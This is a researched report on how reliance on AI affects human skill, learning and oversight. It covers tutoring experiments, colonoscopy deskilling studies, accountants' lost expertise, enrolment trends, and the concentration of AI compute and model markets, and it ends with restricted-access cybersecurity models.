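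How people used the AI does fit this idea. In the fractions repeat, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The four programmers who delegated everything to GPT-4o averaged 39% on the quiz, and the seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. In Othello, players who explained their own reasoning in at least 40% of their messages later did about 1.8 discs better than the group without AI.

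But these people chose how to use the AI, and stronger participants seem to have chosen differently from weaker ones. In Liu and colleagues' study, people in the AI group who said they had ignored the AI solved 89% of the final problems, against 77% in the control group. Both had practised without help, so the AI can't explain the difference. The people who ignored it were probably better at fractions or more determined, even though the easy pretest had found no significant difference.

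The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish school is better evidence, because the researchers decided which classes got it. It used GPT-4, as the chat program did, but with instructions to give hints and withhold the full answer. Pupils who used it scored 127% higher than the control group in practice and almost exactly the same on the exam. The tutor removed nearly all of the harm but produced no extra learning, although its users thought they had done better on the exam.

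Teachers had also given the tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, whereas the chat program got the practice problems right only 51% of the time when asked for the answer. To check whether its users did badly on the exam because it had taught them wrong methods, Bastani and colleagues compared problems it often got wrong with problems it rarely got wrong. Its errors explained little of the exam result, and the researchers concluded that pupils had mostly used it as a crutch.

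Hints are a fairly easy remedy, since the tutor needed only new instructions and some work by teachers, and they can also help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those without help.

Getting people to settle for hints is harder. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes a 12-week chess course in which some students could ask an AI for help whenever they liked. They made about 5 requests per game in the first week and 11 by the last, even though they understood the trade-off. Other students, whose help the system rationed, improved steadily.

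But making people do more of the thinking does not always help. Fan reviews a semester-long trial in which 329 students were much more likely to revise their work when the AI told them what to change than when it only prompted them to reflect. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic conversation while an AI judged their attempts and advised them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation. Fan considers the explanation strong but unproven, because none of the reviewed experiments randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did.

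### Learning less and losing a skill

Most of these experiments measure how much people learned, and a group can learn less than another without getting worse. None of Shen and Tamkin's programmers knew Trio beforehand, so they had no skill in it to lose. In the logic-puzzle experiment, even the cheap-help group was faster at the end than at the start. As Trattner points out, people who practised with AI may score lower than people who practised without it only because practising with AI was less effective.

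The result closest to a loss of skill comes from the repeat experiment on fractions, where people who had asked for answers scored 11 percentage points lower than on their own pretest, while the control group's score barely changed. They can hardly have forgotten fractions in a quarter of an hour, so a change in effort or expectations seems more likely. Liu and colleagues do not know whether it lasts even a few hours, because they tested people immediately. In one experiment included in Fan's review, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied without one. This suggests that the effect on learning can last, but it doesn't show that people lose skills they already had.

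These experiments also don't show what happens to experts. The participants were mainly pupils, online volunteers and programmers new to a library, and most used the AI for less than an hour, not for years like AccComp's accountants. To test that kind of dependence properly, an employer would have to withhold AI from a random half of its experienced staff for years. The evidence on trained professionals, such as doctors who perform colonoscopies, therefore comes mostly from observing them at work.

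### Catching the AI's mistakes

A supervisor usually has the AI's answer and must decide whether it is right. The experiments with fractions, Othello and logic puzzles did not test this skill, because the researchers made sure the AI had the correct answers.

The chat program the Turkish pupils used was often wrong. Bastani and colleagues' estimates imply that, compared with having no AI, using it raised practice marks by about 36 points out of 100 on problems where it never erred, but would lower them by about 9 points on problems where it always made a logical error. Although the pupils had their textbooks and had just reviewed the topic, many evidently accepted wrong answers.

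*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI suggestion and could then change their answer. Switching to a wrong suggestion counted as automation bias. The rate was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The experiment doesn't measure how often people miss a problem because the AI failed to raise it, which may be the more common danger in monitoring work.

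*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI model. The AI multiplied their odds of a correct diagnosis by about 2.5. Accuracy fell with the AI in 32 observations (0.6%), including 12 (0.2%) in which the pathologist had adopted a wrong AI answer.

The 0.2% is a share of all observations, including those where the model was right. Oversight depends on the share of the model's mistakes that people accept. If, hypothetically, the model had been wrong in 2% of observations, pathologists would have adopted one in ten of its mistakes, but only one in fifty if it had been wrong in 10%. These pathologists also had skills they had built without this model, so the trial doesn't show how well people who trained with it would do.

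Even skilled people may not bother to correct an AI's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Staff who keep their skills could therefore still check AI output poorly if their employer's software makes accepting a suggestion quicker than changing it.

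None of these error-catching experiments varied how people had learned the task. A direct test of Bainbridge's argument would train one group with AI and another without it, wait several months, and count how many of a faulty model's mistakes each group caught. Trattner proposes part of this for fact-checking, with a delayed test on new claims, but people would judge those claims without an AI.

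## Studies of skilled workers and of the supply of new experts

Colonoscopy provides some of the most direct evidence on whether experienced professionals get worse at their work after using AI. A doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer if left in place. AI systems now analyse the video live and mark possible growths. Many clinics already record the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Researchers can therefore compare doctors' unassisted work before and after AI is introduced without a special test.

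### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared unassisted colonoscopies before and after four Polish clinics introduced AI in late 2021. The clinics were part of a larger trial that switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

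The clinics also became busier between the two periods. After Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, they used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but that adjustment could not remove any effect of the busier schedule. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues argue that, because the doctors were so experienced, their skills were unlikely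 to drift in so short a time without an outside cause.

The examinations with AI raise another doubt. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. In 20 randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. If the only problem in Poland had been that doctors looked less carefully when they worked without AI, the rate with AI should have been well above 28.4%. Perhaps the patients from the waiting lists had fewer adenomas to find, or the workload affected every examination. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in their control groups had also become used to it, and the Polish data fit either explanation.

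The drop was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, which could be chance. It fell most at the clinics where it had been highest at the start. Doctors there may have had more skill to lose, or their starting rates may have been unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

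A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill after AI was removed. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after it. Three of them improved and three got worse. The seven less experienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Adjusting for differences between patients removed almost all of the remaining gain.

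These results are less contradictory than they look. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days when their unassisted work was measured, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. An earlier eye-tracking experiment found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was helping them, and a habit like that could plausibly wear off within weeks. Such a short decline might barely show in an average over 100 or more examinations, but it would matter if a hospital suddenly lost its AI, because the first few weeks are when the hospital would most need its doctors' own skill.

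The Norwegian measure could also have missed the kind of loss the Polish study found. It counted only polyps that the doctor judged to be at least 5 mm, so it would not show whether a doctor had begun to overlook tiny adenomas. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they mostly ignored the AI, they would have depended on it very little.

A third study, from one hospital in Japan, found no decline over three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations in rooms with and without AI. Doctors who had high detection rates before AI kept improving in the AI-free rooms, and those with low rates showed no significant change. However, the experience doctors gained over those three years could have hidden a loss of skill. In *Reply to Henry and East*, a 2026 response to critics,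 the team wrote that studies of deskilling differ too much to allow definitive conclusions.

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 experienced | 53 |
| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 | 2,356 |
| Period | Six months | About three and a half years | Three years |
| AI use at the time of the later unassisted work | On other days | None, after removal | In other rooms |
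| What counted as a find | Any adenoma | Any polyp of 5 mm or more | Any adenoma |
| Change in unassisted detection | Down 6 points | No significant change | No decline |
| Main alternative explanation | Workload and different patients | Growing experience, especially among the newer doctors | Growing experience |

The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors in Japan. All three studies lack a group of comparable doctors who never used AI over the same months. A decisive study would randomly assign clinics to work with or without AI for at least a year, so that workload and growing experience affected both groups alike. It would then turn the AI off on random days and compare the two groups' unassisted work, using laboratory-confirmed adenomas. After that, it would remove the AI altogether and keep measuring for months to find out how quickly any loss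 of skill faded.

Such a study would need roughly 3,400 unassisted examinations in each group to detect a fall from 28% to 25%, and more in practice, because results from the same doctor tend to be similar. The US health system for military veterans has already come close to the right design. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies that measured how much AI helped by comparing 42 randomly selected facilities with AI devices to 97 without them. Turning the devices off some of the time would show how well the doctors could still do alone.

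### What seven years of reliance did to accountants

The accountants at AccComp had relied on their fixed-assets software for far longer than the Polish doctors had relied on AI, and they had no software-free days. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute their loss of skill to complacency about staying aware of what the program was doing, maintaining their own knowledge, and checking the output. These lapses can reinforce each other. An accountant who stops checking reports is no longer reminded of the depreciation rules, and once they forget the rules, checking is of little use.

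Neither the staff nor the managers had to acknowledge the loss as long as the program worked. Even after the trouble with clients and the tax agency, the accounting manager considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught the team off guard, according to Rinta-Kahila (2024). That view is defensible, since the program had saved long hours of work for years. But a manager who blames the episode on a lapse in attention may see little need to pay for regular practice doing the work by hand.

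The case suggests that the most serious losses occur when people hand over a whole task for years. The colonoscopy studies have much better measurements than these interviews at a single firm, but they cover shorter or partial reliance on AI. Nobody has yet measured the skill of professionals who have handed over a whole task to a modern AI model for several years.

### People who are still learning

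A profession can also lose competence when experienced people retire and their successors have learned less. The best large-scale evidence on learners comes from ALEKS, a mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of ALEKS problem in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but graph problems are much harder to hand to a chatbot because students have to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students were using AI to avoid the work, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time they spent on graph problems after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

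Over the next eleven quarters, relative study time on word problems fell by about 27% among college students and 31% among high-school students. It fell by only 9% among middle-school students and did not detectably change among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who have less freedom to use chatbots. On the platform's college placement tests, students also sped up on word problems when unsupervised, but not when supervised, so it is unlikely that they had simply become more efficient.

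To find out whether students also knew less, the researchers used 6,698 supervised answers to questions the system assigned at random. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students would previously have answered correctly, about 53% would do so now. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which would raise the same 60% to about 74%. A college that relied on the unsupervised results would conclude that its students were improving.

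The evidence on knowledge is weaker than the evidence on study time. The confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds, and the "before" period begins in mid-2020, during the pandemic. Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe anyone using AI, and the study-time data and placement tests covered different students. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth had been an intern there. Still, the pattern agrees with the randomised experiment in Turkey, where pupils who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam. A change in the curriculum would not easily explain why students became worse at word problems under supervision but better at them without it.

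The evidence on trainee doctors is thinner and points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study, linked early training with AI to better colonoscopies later, but it covered only six doctors, too few to settle the question. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 pooled analysis of five randomised trials, found that AI helped trainees detect more adenomas while they were using it. It names their unassisted performance after training as the priority for future research.

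### Fewer people entering

The number of new experts could fall even if those who train become as skilled as before. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported by Business Standard in October. It fell by 18% over two years, which implies a fall of about 7% in the first year, so the decline has accelerated. Graduate enrolment in these subjects fell by 27% over the same two years. Undergraduate enrolment across all subjects rose slightly.

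Press reports link the decline to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs, but enrolment figures can't show why students chose something else. Part of the fall may be a correction, since the field had been one of the fastest growing in higher education. US graduate programmes in computing also depend heavily on foreign students, whose numbers vary with visa policy.

The figures also don't measure skill. If the least interested students are the ones who leave, the average graduate could be more capable. The effect on oversight will take years to appear. Someone who decided against a computing degree in 2026 would have graduated in about 2030 and might have become an experienced software reviewer in the mid-2030s. Until then, the supply of experienced people depends more on whether employers keep hiring and training juniors than on enrolment.

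Mathematics may be losing people who are already well into their training. In October 2026, three MIT researchers, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October.

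These answers are about intentions, and many respondents may stay. People worried about AI may also have been more willing to answer. But where the leavers go matters for oversight as much as how many leave. A mathematician who joins an AI company can still check a proof, but no longer as an outsider.

### What workers report about their own skills

Many doctors fear that AI will erode their skills. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (Marchi and Corbetta, 2026) surveyed 118 specialists in ten countries who examine and treat the lungs with instruments such as bronchoscopes. Routine use of AI would weaken procedural skills, 73% worried, and 83% were concerned that it would keep trainees from developing them. About three quarters feared that their institutions would become fragile if the AI failed. Still, 87% thought AI had high clinical potential. Participants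 in *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, a survey about remote support for ambulance crews, voiced similar fears. One wrote that AI "makes tele-emergency physicians lazy and causes them to lose skills".

The lung specialists were mostly predicting, because their field still uses little AI. The questionnaire may also have influenced some answers. Only 38% already knew the term automation bias, but 81% called it clinically relevant once the survey had defined it. Published research can also feed such fears. Marchi and Corbetta describe the Polish colonoscopy study as the first prospective demonstration of deskilling from AI, although it was retrospective and was presented as hypothesis-generating. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes more cautiously that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such harm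 is.

People who use AI every day are not much better at reporting a loss of skill. The accountants at AccComp didn't notice theirs, and the Turkish pupils who learned less with a chatbot didn't think they had learned less. Others have reasons to hide how much they rely on AI. Rismanchian and colleagues describe an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of the students whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it. Self-reports can therefore be wrong in both directions, because doctors may fear a loss that hasn't happened and heavy users may not notice one that has. Surveys are more useful for finding out which remedies people would accept. Among the lung specialists, 84% saw a need for training sessions without AI, and 70% supported rules such as a minimum number of procedures without it.

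### Compulsory practice without AI

Supporters of such rules usually point to aviation. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Airlines must also train them in a simulator to fly departures and arrivals by hand, to control the aircraft at low speed and to recover from a stall. These rules prescribe exercises but do not set a minimum number of hours flown by hand. Since 2013, the FAA has encouraged but not required airlines to let pilots fly manually on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable.

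Research on pilots supports the idea that practice matters but doesn't show how much is enough. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots in a simulator (*Flying the Needles*, 2016). Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew a manual approach less accurately than short-haul pilots. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning had held up fairly well even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Neither study randomly assigned pilots to more or less practice.

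If office work resembles flying in this respect, practice has to include the judgments that people normally leave to the AI. For example, if the AI picks out the suspicious entries in a tax case and the examiner then types up the case by hand, the examiner has practised very little of that judgment.

Doctors have proposed similar practice for medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, recommends periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off. It also recommends that hospitals track doctors' performance with and without AI separately. Separate tracking would have helped AccComp, whose managers could see only the combined output of the accountants and the program. Van de Sande and colleagues do not regard every loss of skill as harmful, because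 a doctor who spends less effort spotting polyps may have more attention left for exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth.

If the AI works, doctors who practise without it on real patients will find fewer adenomas. If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points, the average in the randomised trials, a clinic that switched it off one day in ten would find adenomas in about 8 fewer patients per 1,000. The difference would be close to zero for doctors like the experienced Norwegians, who did no better with AI. Practising on simulators avoids the problem but takes money and staff time.

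No hospital, agency or firm appears to require its experienced staff to work regularly without AI. The Polish trial is the nearest thing to a test of such a requirement, though it wasn't designed as one. The trial switched the AI off on certain dates, so the doctors did 47% of their examinations without it in the months after its introduction, far more than anyone proposes as compulsory practice. If AI did cause their detection rate to fall, those examinations didn't prevent it. The Japanese doctors also alternated between rooms with and without AI, and their unassisted detection rate didn't fall. One possible reason for the Polish result is that doctors who overlook an adenoma usually don't find out, so they get little feedback from working without AI. Practice might work better if a colleague, or the AI itself, reviewed the recordings afterwards and showed the doctors what they had missed.

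## Measurements of how concentrated AI is

An organisation can manage without a particular AI model if its staff can still do the work themselves, or if it can switch to a model sold by another company. Whether there are enough sellers depends on the layer of the supply chain. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and three receive most of what American businesses spend on access to models. But on a popular service that lets developers choose among hundreds of models, each company's models handle less than a third of the requests.

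### Computing power

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch converts different chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, based on how many simple calculations each can do per second.

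Epoch bases its estimate on chipmakers' accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the data leave out chips smuggled into China. They also include chips that have been delivered but may not be switched on for months. The upward trend is probably more reliable than the exact level, since much the same limitations affect both dates.

The supply of chips is more concentrated than their ownership. Küsters and Kullas (2026) put Nvidia's share at 80% to 92% in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, a paper from the think tank Centre for European Policy. The 92% comes from figures for plug-in graphics cards, including gaming cards. The source they cite for AI training chips gives 80% to 90%.

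Cloud companies rent out many of the chips they own, so Epoch also estimates who uses them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 0.6 million. The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it may have been using more computing power than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American developers so far, though Epoch believes these five had the most computing power of any AI developers.

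Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but some were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The five developers would then have used 38% of the world's working capacity in the first case and 51% in the second. Epoch concluded in May 2026 that their share was probably under half. That still looks likely, but it depends on how long installation takes.

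Much of the remaining capacity runs other systems, such as those that choose posts and advertisements on social media, or smaller developers' models. In principle, some of it could run a substitute if a leading provider withdrew its model, but the same five cloud and technology companies own most of it.

The spare capacity may also shrink. In an illustration by Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's computing power and expand a third faster each year than the world as a whole. Their share would double to 40% after two and a half years and reach about 80% after five. This is not a forecast, and Epoch expects their growth to slow once they can no longer expand by taking a larger share of the total.

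### Spending on models

The most widely quoted market shares come from the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures. In the firm's annual report on AI in business, *2025*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Meta, Cohere, Mistral and many smaller developers shared the remaining 12%.

Economists often summarise such figures with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share. A market with a single seller scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with ten equal sellers scores 1,000. For the three leading providers, the calculation is:

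40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

The remaining 12% would add 144 points if one company had all of it, and almost nothing if hundreds of companies shared it. The full index is therefore between 2,770 and 2,914, about the same as for a market with three and a half companies of equal size.

The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission use this index to assess mergers. Their 2023 guidelines call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated, and presume that a merger in such a market harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points. A merger between companies with market shares of *a* and *b* percent raises the index by 2*ab*, so Google could trigger the presumption by buying a rival with 3% of the market (2 × 21 × 3 = 126). The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the threshold at 2,500, which this market would also have exceeded. It is not illegal for an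 existing market to exceed either threshold.

Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and has an interest in its success. Its estimates combine a survey of 495 American business decision-makers with published financial figures and its own judgment about how much weight to give each customer. But the conclusion that the market is highly concentrated doesn't depend much on Anthropic's exact share. If Anthropic had 30% and OpenAI had the other ten points, the three companies would still contribute 2,710 to the index. If small providers had those ten points instead, the three would contribute 2,070, still above 1,800.

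These figures cover only direct access to models, on which businesses spent about $12.5 billion in 2025. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) applies the three companies' combined share to the whole $37 billion that businesses spent on generative AI. But about $19 billion of that went to finished applications, where start-ups earned 63% of the revenue. The applications market may be less competitive than it looks, because many applications run on the same few models. Cursor, a popular programming tool, relied largely on Anthropic's models while competing with Anthropic's own programming tool.

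Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, counts customers instead of dollars. Its monthly index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a business as an AI user if it paid for any AI product that month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). In October 2026, 44.8% of the businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). These percentages can't go into the concentration index, because a business that pays two providers counts for both.

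They also give a small subscription the same weight as a contract worth millions. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, found that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. The median business spent $16.32 per employee per month on AI. A provider would notice losing one of its largest customers, but an ordinary business has little such leverage.

### Leaders that change places

These markets have not had a stable leader. Menlo estimates that OpenAI had 50% of business spending in 2023, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%. By mid-2025, Anthropic led OpenAI by 32% to 25%, according to Tully, Das and colleagues' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025). In Ramp's adoption data, Anthropic took the lead only in April 2026, by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Menlo's interest in Anthropic could explain some of the difference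 between the two datasets, but so could higher spending per Anthropic customer. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) warns against treating Anthropic as the definitive leader.

A market can stay concentrated even when its leader changes. The three companies' shares in 2023 contribute 2,693 to the index, close to the 2,770 at the end of 2025. Still, a provider that can lose half its share in two years has a reason to listen to its customers.

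In March 2024, Küsters and Kullas's think tank described the market for AI models as winner-takes-most. By January 2026, the two had found real competition among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, more than they had expected, with open-weight models as workable alternatives. They were considerably less worried about this market but as worried as before about computing power, and they thought the cost of the next generation of models could concentrate the market again.

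Their conclusion is compatible with Menlo's figures, because several companies can offer good models while three of them earn most of the money. Küsters and Kullas also point out that the speed of change is a problem for regulators, because the market could reverse several times during a competition investigation, which usually takes three to five years.

### Traffic on routing services

The strongest evidence against concentration comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to models from dozens of companies. Usage there is usually measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Most of the popular open-weight models are Chinese. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in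 Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026) counted six Chinese models among the nine most used in the week to 22 November. Those six handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens.

Closed models still received nearly three quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter, which implies that their tokens cost roughly nine times as much on average. Token counts also weight automated agents heavily, because agents reread their own work at every step. In October 2026, the average agent request carried about 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request that appeared to come from a human.

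Counting requests avoids that problem. Of the text requests OpenRouter recorded in the week of 19 October, 26.5% went to models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, 18.5% to OpenAI's and 5.5% to Anthropic's. The shares of all the developers OpenRouter lists give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 1,630, below the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

But OpenRouter's users are a small and unusual part of the market. Küsters and Kullas cite an estimate by the economists Nagle and Yue that OpenRouter handles about 1% of the world's use of language models. Its data leave out anyone who buys directly from a provider or through a cloud company, everyone who uses a consumer product such as ChatGPT, and organisations that run open-weight models on their own machines.

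Few of Ramp's customers use services of this kind so far. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that 6.4% of businesses that bought AI in August 2026 used one, or 3.6% of all businesses. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that 96.4% of the businesses using such services in June also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Most had therefore added cheaper models without giving up the leading ones. Ramp's figures cover only American businesses, and usage could be quite different among individual developers or in other countries.

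The same two companies can look large or small depending on the measure:

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power owned, end of 2025 | Very little | Very little | Epoch AI |
| Share of the world's working computing power used, end of 2025 | 11–15% | 7–10% | Calculated from Epoch AI |
| Share of business spending on model access, 2025 | 27% | 40% | Tully and colleagues |
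| American businesses paying, October 2026 | 40.6% | 44.8% | Kharazian |
| Share of requests on OpenRouter, October 2026 | 18.5% | 5.5% | OpenRouter |

### Why market share is a poor measure of dependence

Market share does not measure dependence, which is about what happens to a particular buyer who loses the product. Nobody could have predicted AccComp's trouble from the market share of the company that supplied its accounting program. A hospital that buys from the only seller may cope well with losing the product if its radiologists still read scans competently without help, while one with ten sellers to choose from may struggle if it needs a year to test and install a replacement.

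Many businesses seem able to switch AI providers. In Ramp's October data, 56.8% of businesses paid for some AI product, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. At least 28.6% therefore paid both (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8), which is half of those that paid for AI. Kharazian (2026), in *Anthropic's breakout month*, reported an overlap of only 16% in early 2026 and 8% a year earlier. But having two subscriptions does not necessarily give a business a fallback. Kharazian suggests that engineers may prefer one model and the sales team another, in which case neither team has tried doing its own work with the other's model.

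Some customers stay with a provider when a cheaper alternative is available. Nagle and Yue found that closed models handled 80% of tokens on OpenRouter in 2025 although they cost six times as much on average, and that users often chose them over open models that were cheaper and better. Habit, brand loyalty and the effort or expense of switching could all explain this. Yet open-weight models had most of the traffic on OpenRouter a year later, so developers there were evidently able to switch. OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy because it offers every model through the same connection. A hospital that has to test a new model on its own patients' scans would take much longer to switch.

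Switching is also less useful if the substitute shares a weakness with the original. OpenAI rents computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. But OpenAI has also signed contracts with Amazon and Google, so all three leading providers can now use Google's machines. Anthropic has agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, a direct competitor, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of each service would keep running if one of the clouds failed or ended a contract.

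Brookings notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restrict the use of their services to develop competing models, and that Anthropic's terms extend to competing products. A software company that loses access to one provider's models for this reason might find that the other two object as well. Brookings regards Chinese open-weight models as a way around such restrictions, though these models trail the best closed ones by some months.

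Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all subject to American law. If the index measured concentration by country instead of by company, their combined 88% share of business spending would alone contribute 7,744 points. The five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power are also American. A French tax office that uses Anthropic's model and keeps OpenAI's in reserve is protected against a failure at Anthropic, but not against an American order that stops both companies from serving it.

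## Abilities strongest in company models, and how their output is checked

Market shares cover only the models that companies sell. In 2026, some of the most striking results came from models their makers kept for themselves or offered only to approved customers, so outsiders couldn't get the same ability by switching suppliers. How much this weakens oversight depends on whether outsiders can check results they can't produce themselves.

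### Four abilities

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model searches software for security flaws and writes exploits, programs that use those flaws to attack a system. Anthropic's own account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

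About 50 organisations had access at first, according to Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026). By November, Anthropic was selling a newer version under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is the same underlying model, but organisations must apply for it and Anthropic decides who qualifies. OpenAI announced a similar plan in September. It rated its Astra model's cybersecurity abilities as "critical" and intended to limit the strongest to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

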